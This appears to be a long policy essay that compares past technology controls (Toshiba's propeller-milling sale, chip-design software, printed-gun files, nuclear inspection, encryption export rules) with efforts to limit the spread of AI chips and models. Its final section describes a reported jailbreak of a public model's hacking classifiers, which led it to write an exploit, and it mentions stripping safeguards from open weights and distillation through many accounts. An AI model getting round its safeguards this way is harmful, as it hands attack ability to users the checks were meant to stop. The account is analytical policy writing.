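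Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before Toshiba Machine installed any equipment, so its machines cannot explain the whole change. The Victor III class, which first went to sea in 1978, was the first to surprise the US Navy by its quietness, and the navy had grasped how quiet it was by 1981. Soviet builders had probably dealt first with the machinery inside the hull, for instance by mounting generators on rafts that absorb vibration. But the propeller was still audible. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, testified in 1984 that low-frequency listening gear detected the Victor III every time, and that the navy needed to pursue the tones from its propeller blades. Multi-axis milling could help reduce this remaining noise. By the mid-1980s the Akula class combined quieter machinery with better propellers and was about as quiet as many American submarines.

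In its defence, Toshiba also cited employees who reported seeing propeller-milling machines from a French company, Forest Line, when they installed Toshiba's own in 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* quotes an American government source who replied that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". American officials later gave conflicting accounts of this order of events. They also changed their minds about which machines made submarine propellers, deciding that the five-axis batch did and that the nine-axis batch made propellers for aircraft carriers.

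The larger estimates came from people with something to gain. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer who worked on the affair recalled that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and submarine detection. The machines most likely helped a programme that was already under way, by an amount that nobody outside the Soviet shipyards could measure. The Tokyo court found no proof that the sale had interfered with international peace and security.

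### The penalties

The machines had been running for years by the time the affair became public. A disgruntled employee of the trading firm wrote to CoCom about the sale, reportedly after nobody would pay him to keep quiet. American officials first raised it with Tokyo in 1986, and Japan denied it until 1987. That May, the Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year. King's College London puts the lost business at over $100 million, or 12 per cent of the company's exports. The chairman and president of Toshiba Corporation resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Japan and Norway both hired more licensing staff.

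The criminal penalties were much lighter, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed. In March 1988, the Tokyo District Court could convict Toshiba Machine only for supplying the later cutter heads and programs. It fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two managers suspended sentences of ten months and a year. By then, Japan had lengthened both the time limit and the maximum prison term to five years.

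Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers on the Capitol grounds, and the Senate voted to shut the whole group out of the American market. American companies that depended on Toshiba parts lobbied hard against this. The final sanctions, set out in an order in the National Archives' *Executive Orders*, barred imports from the two subsidiaries for three years, but the parent companies lost only federal contracts and kept their consumer trade. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of technology security, had opposed the harsher bill even though he thought the sale had done great harm. In an interview reprinted in Current News' *Technology Security* (1988), he objected that Congress would be punishing the companies under a law passed after the offence.

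CoCom's rule should have been among the easiest to enforce, because few firms could build a 220-tonne propeller mill and such a machine was hard to hide. Yet Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported in October 1987. Much of this equipment reached military plants. The rule forced buyers to find dishonest sellers and pay for elaborate deceptions, which probably delayed them. If the Pentagon's estimate of seven to ten years was anywhere near right, stricter enforcement could have gained about that much time. But exporters could get around the rule if even one or two members failed to enforce it.

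### Chip-design software

A modern chip may contain tens of billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers write a description of what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into logic gates, places them on the chip, routes the wires between them and checks that signals will arrive in time. EDA software is a choke point, even though it is only code, because three companies dominate the market: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but has much of its business in the United States.

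In August 2022 the US Commerce Department published a rule, effective that October, requiring licences to export software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on every side, reducing leakage when the transistor is very small. Manufacturers were then starting to use the design in their most advanced chips. The rule, which did not cover older design software, carried out a decision by the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of 42 countries that took over CoCom's role in 1996. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that the wider American restrictions on advanced chips, which also began in October 2022, cover software specialised for designing them too.

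A much broader restriction followed in May 2025, when the department told the three companies that they needed licences to sell design software to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare-earth exports. The requirement lasted about six weeks, which was too short to show whether it would have slowed Chinese chip design. The episode showed that Washington was willing to trade the restriction away, and it gave Chinese chip designers a reason to support domestic suppliers of EDA software.

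Restricting such software is possible because a copy alone soon loses much of its value. A design team also needs licence keys, updates, technical support and files from a chip factory that describe its manufacturing process. A pirated version can still be used to design a chip, but it becomes outdated as factories change their methods. The restrictions have the same weakness as those on machine tools, which is that sellers can conceal the real user, as they did in the Toshiba case. This happened again at Cadence, which agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of design tools to a Chinese military university, some of them through a customer that was a front for it.

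### Software that anyone can get

Export rules usually exempt software that is easy to obtain. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement and the European Union's regulation on dual-use goods both exclude software that is "generally available to the public". The Wassenaar exemption covers software that shops sell to anyone without restriction and that buyers can install without substantial help from the supplier. It also covers software in the public domain. Encryption has separate rules.

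The main reason is that refusing a licence to one customer achieves nothing if that customer can buy the same program in a shop or download it, and it costs the exporter a sale. Governments would also need to license millions of harmless transactions. In democracies, a rule against publishing software can also come close to a rule against publishing ideas. The condition about the supplier's help is sensible too, because a program that needs a team of engineers to install it is easier to withhold, as the six visits to Leningrad suggest.

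American law has long made a similar exception for goods that the target country can get elsewhere, and its use has been contentious. In 1976 an American firm, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused, then reversed its decision because the Soviet Union could get comparable presses from France. CoCom still blocked the sale, because France had never admitted supplying any. Wrubel cites this as an example of how CoCom members evaded the system. Bryen, by contrast, called the argument from foreign availability "a fraud" and accused the Commerce Department of using it to lift controls on highly sensitive equipment, such as supercomputers.

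An exemption for published software also gives anyone who wants to put a dangerous program beyond the reach of export law a reason to publish it, because the exemption depends on how widely available a program is and not on what people can do with it. This problem reached the courts with the printed-gun files.

### The Liberator and its successors

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, and his group Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic, with an ordinary nail as the firing pin. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the group to remove the files while it decided whether posting them amounted to exporting weapons data without a licence. The group complied, but file-sharing sites already had copies, so the order had almost no effect on whether a determined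 person could get the files.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its freedom of speech. A federal appeals court declined in 2016 to suspend the order while the case continued. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the group publish, but several states then sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release. In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. Those rules normally exempt published software, but they now cover gun files posted online in a form ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer, such as G-code. The Seattle court blocked this change too, until a different appeals court ruled in 2021 that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision. Neither appeals court decided whether a gun file is protected speech.

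In the meantime the designs improved. In 2020 another group released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine for people who can't easily buy factory-made gun parts. Rebels in Myanmar have used it in combat. Its documentation goes beyond the shape of each part, which the Liberator's files also gave, and explains how to make a barrel at home. It conveys a lot of a gunsmith's know-how, much as the Japanese government's technical dictionary helped readers learn about British machinery.

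American states have since tried to restrict people who share the files and, more recently, the printers themselves. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give gun-printing files to residents who are not licensed manufacturers. A California law of October 2025 widened liability for people who help others make guns illegally, including by distributing such files. In early 2026, lawmakers in New York, California and Washington State considered requiring 3D printers to detect gun parts and block their printing.

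Blocking gun parts reliably is hard. A printer receives an unlabeled list of movements, and a gun's frame can resemble a bracket or a tool handle. A strict filter will block harmless parts, while a user can get past a loose one by splitting a part in two or altering its outline. Many printers also run open-source control software that their owners can replace. The proposals may still stop casual users, who make up a large share of the people a gun law is meant to deter, but they are less likely to stop anyone with enough skill to finish a working weapon.

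### How far the comparison with AI goes

CAD/CAM did not give a small group the power of a state in any of these cases. The Toshiba machines helped a navy that already had some 350 submarines, and a printed pistol arms one person. CAD/CAM reduces the work of turning a design into a part, sometimes enormously, but somebody has to want the part and know what shape it should be. A milling machine can cut a noisy propeller as easily as a quiet one. Soviet naval engineers needed Walker's information to know how easily their submarines could be detected, and their own knowledge of how water flows around a blade to design quieter propellers. Kongsberg's software helped with the design but did not replace the people who used it.

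A machine tool does not act against its owner in any strict sense either. A bad program can drive the cutter into the table, but the controller only runs its code until the code ends or an operator presses the stop button, and it does nothing more until it is given another program.

CAD/CAM is therefore a fair precedent for AI that works as a drafting tool, such as a model that writes tool paths at a machinist's request, but a poor one for AI that supplies the missing expertise or decides for itself what to do next. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems did the design work with little human direction, a prospect it describes as distant. More people would be able to solve hard engineering problems, including harmful ones. A country could also switch more easily from civilian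 to military products, because it would not have to wait years for human specialists to change fields. The need for skilled people, which remained an obstacle after every leak described above, would shrink.

Göpfert and colleagues also worry about losing engineers as a check on their employers, since engineers can object to a project or expose it. The Toshiba case gives mixed evidence. One of the convicted managers disapproved of the sale but followed his superiors' instructions, and the company went ahead despite other internal objections. But an employee of the trading firm, whatever his motives, wrote to CoCom about the sale.

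## Nuclear weapons: a jump in quantity that was treated as a new kind of problem

In August 1945, one aircraft did as much damage to Hiroshima as about 200 bombers could have done with ordinary bombs. Within months, governments were discussing forms of international control that no earlier explosive had seemed to need. People who argue that a large enough increase in quantity can change the nature of a problem usually start with this example. But some experts at the time thought the atomic bomb was just a bigger bomb, and the numbers support that view more than one might expect.

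### The jump in explosive power

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looks for past cases of sudden technological progress. The group's *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) compares explosives by relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one unit of weight of the explosive. This figure rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

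*The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) estimates that the first nuclear bombs were equivalent to about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Explosive power per weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, so each doubling had taken at least 550 years, and the first bombs added more than eleven doublings at once. A later AI Impacts page, *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Assuming steady linear progress instead, or leaving out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

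A chain reaction has a threshold, so a lump of uranium that is too small will not explode. AI Impacts doubts that this threshold explains the size of the jump, which seems to come from the far greater energy in atomic nuclei than in chemical bonds. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and that physicists recognised the possibility of a bomb only when it was already well worth pursuing on a huge scale. The world therefore had no long series of weak nuclear bombs to get used to.

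Cost tells a different story. AI Impacts estimated what it cost to produce the explosive power of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, average including development | $111,000 |
| A recent American plan for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

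On these figures, the first atomic bombs gave no more explosive power per dollar than conventional explosives. The evidence is thin. The cost of making one more atomic bomb comes from what the pilot told an admiral who asked him just before the flight to Nagasaki, and the prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of a conventional bomb. Grace (2015) points out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that aircraft and crews probably cost much more than the bombs they carried, and that an atomic attack needed far fewer planes and crews.

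Any parity in cost between atomic bombs and TNT was unlikely to last more than a few years. In 1946 Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, expected the price of a bomb to fall from about $25 million to about $1 million with existing factories. By AI Impacts' conversion, the lower price is roughly $670 per ton of TNT equivalent, about a sixteenth of the price of TNT.

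### How much depends on the measure

AI Impacts' survey of 37 technological trends found ten events that clearly moved a trend at least a century ahead of where its earlier pace would have taken it. The atomic bomb was one of them. Others include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how to calculate the size of a jump. A researcher fits a line or an exponential curve to the earlier data, works out how many years that trend would have taken to reach the new value, and subtracts the years that actually passed. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, which is a jump of 95 years. A jump of at least 100 years counts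 as "large". It also counts as "robust" if the researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new value really departed from it.

Those judgements can change the answer a great deal. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following a steeper curve that also fits the data. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was a huge advance for short messages but no advance for those of more than about 1,400 words, which would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are.

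One reader took the objection further in a discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post by the group's Rick Korzekwa. The reader argued that anyone free to choose the measure and period can make any technology look smooth, so a smooth trend explains nothing. In the reader's view, what mattered about the bomb was a fact of physics that nobody could have learned by extending a line through old data: nuclear fuel holds about a million times as much energy as the same weight of chemical explosive. Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not a law, and that nuclear weapons were an exception. The first version of most inventions is nearly useless, but the material for a bomb was so scarce and expensive that the designers had strong reasons to make the first ones work as weapons.

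The objection is a good reason not to choose a measure after seeing the result, but it matters less when the measure is relevant to a question somebody faced. A finance minister would want to know the cost per ton of explosive power, which was high for the first bombs, while an air-defence commander would want to know what happens to a city if a single aircraft gets through.

### A bigger bomb or a new problem

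The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied the results of the wartime bombing, compared the two atomic attacks with the firebombing of Tokyo. Its chapter *How the Atomic Bomb Works* gives these figures:

| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo, 9 March 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1 | 1 | 279 |
| Bomb load | One atomic bomb | One atomic bomb | 1,667 tons |
| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 |
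| Killed and missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 |

Tokyo suffered the most destruction and the most deaths. Someone who judged weapons by the worst they had done to a city could reasonably conclude that the atomic bomb had added little. Alexander de Seversky, a well-known air power advocate, went further after visiting Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Time reported that he considered the atomic bomb just another bomb and thought flimsy Japanese buildings explained much of the damage. In an American city of steel and concrete, he believed, it would have done no more damage than a ten-ton TNT bomb.

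Seversky had a point about reinforced-concrete buildings, since the Survey found structural damage to them within an area of only 0.05 square miles at Hiroshima. But fire gutted some of the buildings that remained standing, and heat and radiation killed people well beyond that area. The Survey calculated that the Nagasaki bomb was effective against brick buildings over an area 225 times that of a ten-ton bomb. It also estimated that matching the damage and casualties with ordinary bombs would have taken 210 B-29 bombers at Hiroshima and 120 at Nagasaki.

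Some officers of the US Army Air Forces similarly argued that two days of routine bombing could have done as much damage to Hiroshima as the atomic bomb did. Five Yale scholars answered them in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which became a founding text of nuclear strategy. Its editor, Bernard Brodie, agreed about the two days but assumed that the raids would take at least 500 bombers. If each carried an atomic bomb, they could destroy 500 cities like Hiroshima in the same time.

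Brodie's better argument was about defence. On 28 August 1944, Germany sent 101 V-1 flying bombs towards London, and British defences shot down 97 of them. That was their best day. Had the other four carried atomic bombs, Brodie wrote, the survivors would not have thought much of the record. His reasoning amounts to a threshold. If *N* bombs approach, the defence stops a share *p* of them, each hit does damage *d*, and the city can absorb damage *D* and still function, then the city holds out as long as

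*N*(1 − *p*)*d* < *D*

With ordinary explosives, *d* is tiny compared with *D*, so raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.96 is a major success. Once *d* is as large as *D*, the defence has to stop every bomb, because a single hit is enough. That is nearly impossible against a large attack. If a defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 bombs, and the chances are independent, it stops them all only about 37 per cent of the time. More guns and faster fighters, which had helped defend London, would no longer protect a city.

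In *Implications for Military Policy*, a chapter of the same book, Brodie (1946) accepted that TNT and firebombs could destroy a city as thoroughly as an atomic bomb. The essential change, he thought, was that the bomb could do so in much less time, an early form of the argument from speed. He argued that since no defence would be good enough, a country's safety would depend on convincing attackers that they would suffer the same destruction in return. The American military establishment had existed mainly to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

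He added that it could have almost no other useful purpose. He was wrong, as American forces were fighting a large conventional war in Korea within five years. The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* was more accurate in arguing that the country would still need armies, navies and air forces. But Brodie was right about nuclear attack, his main concern. Nobody has built a defence that could reliably save cities from a large one, and the nuclear powers have relied on the threat of retaliation ever since. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) says that some of his predictions failed but that nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future.

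### Uranium, plutonium and inspectors

Deterrence does not stop other countries from getting the bomb. In a message to Congress, President Truman called atomic energy "too revolutionary to consider in the framework of old ideas" and asked Congress to consider international control (Truman Library, 1945). In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. The United States had already passed a law that kept its nuclear secrets even from Britain, its wartime ally.

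Frederick Dunn, who wrote the introduction to *The Absolute Weapon*, saw why an ordinary treaty would not be enough. The more faithfully everyone else disarmed, the more a cheat would gain, because a single secret stockpile in a world without bombs would be a monopoly. He reviewed the ways states had made each other keep promises, including oaths and hostages, and thought only inspection looked promising. Governments had already tried inspection with narcotics, but it had hardly worked against violations that governments condoned, and nuclear inspection would have to be almost infallible.

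Inspection is feasible because a bomb needs material that is hard to make. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons generally use about 90 per cent. The other option is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel. A chemical plant then has to separate it from intensely radioactive waste. About 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget went on building factories and producing these materials.

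The gap between reactor fuel and bomb material is smaller than those percentages suggest, because enriching uranium to 4 per cent takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90. A plant large enough to fuel one big power reactor could make material for about twenty bombs a year if its centrifuges were rearranged, so an outsider cannot judge the owner's intentions from the equipment. But enrichment plants, unlike machine tools, are few, and inspectors can visit them without entering a large share of a country's factories. This is why Vaynman and Volpe put nuclear technology among the cases where states can often tolerate intrusive inspection.

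The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, does the inspecting. Its inspectors install cameras and seals, take samples and check the operator's accounts. For any period, they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 left. If inspectors find only 102, 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. This accounting is weaker at large plants, because a measurement error of 1 per cent at a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year is 80 kilograms. It also cannot find undeclared plants. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected its declared material, and after the programme came to light in 1991, the agency sought the right to visit more places and ask for more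 information.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

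States have supplemented the treaty with coercion, including military force. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to give up work that could have led to weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. The United States and its allies have also used sanctions and sabotage, and in 2003 they invaded Iraq to remove weapons programmes that turned out no longer to exist.

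### Why there are only nine

In March 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy told reporters that without a test ban there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to the summary by Real Time 1960s. He also mentioned 25 as a possibility. Today there are nine: the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. A partial test ban followed a few months after Kennedy spoke, but it still allowed underground tests, so it can hardly explain the whole gap between his forecast and today's number.

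Scholars disagree about the cause. Montgomery sets out several explanations in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. Some concern the difficulty of building nuclear weapons, which takes tacit knowledge, a strong industrial base and an organisation that can run a complex project. Personalist dictatorships seem to pursue the bomb more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they manage their programmes badly. Other explanations concern motive. Sweden, Switzerland, Japan, Australia and West Germany all explored nuclear weapons and stopped, apparently because they lacked a strong enough reason to continue. Norms against the bomb, export controls and sabotage may also have held governments back.

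None of these explanations fits every country. Difficulty may explain Libya, which had little of the necessary expertise, but it is a poor explanation for Sweden or Japan. American protection probably gave Japan and West Germany less reason to build nuclear weapons, but Sweden and Switzerland had no alliance with the United States.

The network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, may be weaker evidence that nonproliferation fails than it looks. Khan stole centrifuge designs from a European company, Urenco, and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that the theft slowed Pakistan's centrifuge development. The plans were incomplete and described a design that Urenco had already abandoned, and nobody explained why its engineers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed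 simpler ones themselves took an average of two. American and British intelligence also penetrated the network, which helped them seize a shipment to Libya in 2003 and learn what the buyers were doing.

Montgomery is persuasive about the delays, but Pakistan still got the bomb. North Korea tested a plutonium weapon in 2006 and later got a second route to bomb material by making centrifuges from a better Pakistani design. The two-year average also weakens the case that export controls explain the small number of nuclear states. If a competent country can design a simple centrifuge that quickly, many countries without nuclear weapons could probably have built them and chose not to. The restrictions most likely worked by making a weapons programme slower and easier to detect, which gave other governments time to threaten, bargain or offer protection.

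### What made it a difference in kind

The failure of the old method of defence is stronger evidence of a new kind of problem than the creation of new institutions, which could be an overreaction by governments. Before 1945 a country could improve its air defences and expect to lose fewer buildings and people. Once one bomb could destroy a city, gradual improvements no longer kept people safe, and governments needed deterrence and intrusive inspection instead. This is a threshold difference in Adler's sense, because the damage from one hit passed a critical value, the amount a city could absorb.

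The change affected states far more than small groups. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* considers non-state groups unlikely to get the bomb, because it is so complex and expensive to build. The change also had little to do with loss of control in the strict sense, because a bomb cannot choose a target or resist being dismantled. A nuclear weapon can still go off by accident, and an officer can fire one without orders, so the nuclear powers use coded locks and rules that require two people to act together.

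The threshold made new methods necessary but did not guarantee that they would work. Inspection worked as well as it did because nuclear material is physical and scarce, which matters for applying the nuclear model to AI. Removing 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves the store 8 kilograms lighter, but the original files for a printed pistol were still there after 100,000 people had downloaded them.

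## AI chips and models: attempts to limit their spread

A government trying to contain software can't weigh it, as inspectors can weigh plutonium. The United States nevertheless tried to contain encryption software in the 1990s by restricting its export. This software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed encryption programs as munitions, and a company needed a licence to sell one abroad. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the police feared that criminals would send messages they couldn't intercept.

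### The encryption controls

The government did license exports of weak encryption. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In the mid-1990s exporters could easily get permission for 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion values. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to most other people. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

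Anyone who wanted stronger encryption could already get it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators investigated him for about three years for possible violations of the Arms Export Control Act, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

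Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley student, sued because the government wanted him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel held that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never did. In 2000 a different appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but did not strike down the rules, so "code is speech" is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests.

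The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the courts had settled the matter. Companies could now export most commercial encryption after a single review, and anyone could post source code online after notifying the government. In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted weak "export-grade" keys, left over from the old restrictions, and that an attacker could force a secure connection to use them.

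For several years the controls kept strong encryption out of the products most foreigners used, which presumably helped American eavesdroppers. But anyone willing to download PGP could still get strong encryption.

### What there is to contain

Zimmermann could write PGP by himself, but nobody can train a frontier model alone, because it takes many thousands of specialised chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones. The chips give governments a physical object to control, and the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

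The first rule applied only to chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia then made the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it in China until the Commerce Department closed the loophole a year later. CoCom's rule on milling machines had a similar flaw, because it was based on the number of axes, which Toshiba Machine could change by using a different controller.

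Smugglers get around the rules too. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data centre in another country without moving any chips.

Training on these chips produces a model's weights, or trained parameters. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*), so it fits on an ordinary hard drive. Someone can steal weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

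Often nobody needs to steal a model, because its developer publishes it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that the developer can then no longer monitor use, ban a user or withdraw the model, and that other people can strip out its safeguards. They can also build on it. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report about Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, reports more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

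Most users of closed models never receive any weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so the developer can watch what they do and cut them off. But the answers themselves can transfer a good deal of the model's ability through distillation. A rival developer sends the stronger model a large set of questions *x*₁, *x*₂, … and saves its answers *y*₁, *y*₂, … It then adjusts its own model's parameters to make

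−Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

as small as possible, where *p* is the probability that its own model would give that answer to that question. The weaker model gradually learns to answer as the stronger one would, including questions that were not in the set. Each query can look like one from an ordinary customer, and a rival can spread them over thousands of accounts.

Methods and people are even harder to contain. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the main techniques for building these systems are well known. In the United States, much of the expertise belongs to foreigners. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo that more than two-thirds of the leading AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. Britain tried to keep its mechanics from leaving, but a rule against sharing AI with foreigners would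 shut engineers at many American laboratories out of their own work.

### The order of June 2026

For almost four years, American AI controls focused on chips. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would also have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. In June 2026, the government restricted two models directly.

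Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block anything that looks like hacking.

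According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June required the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all its customers.

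The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail, and press reports gave different reasons for it. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or got round its safeguards. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down for a few weeks while the government strengthened its own defences. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos.

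The order did not fit any of these worries well. A jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner, and a spy can use an American's account. Fear of Chinese and Russian intelligence would not explain why it cut off customers in Canada.

Anthropic said the jailbreak was minor. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit it. When Anthropic tested other models, many weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. The company was defending its own product, but more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting it. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order withheld from foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

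The government's case rests on more than that one jailbreak. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept this ability from Fable's users. An official who saw a small flaw in those safeguards might reasonably wonder about larger ones. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

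The technique also showed how hard it is to tell civilian from harmful use. Its users essentially asked the model to read code and fix its flaws, as a defender would. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The proposed filters for 3D printers have the same difficulty telling gun parts from brackets.

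Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available to subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was no coincidence and describe it as the market's reply. Willison's more exact chronology puts the release of the open weights on 16 June. Z.ai could not have trained a model of that size overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and the marketing. But the marketing was effective, because Washington cannot switch off a model that runs on a customer's own hardware.

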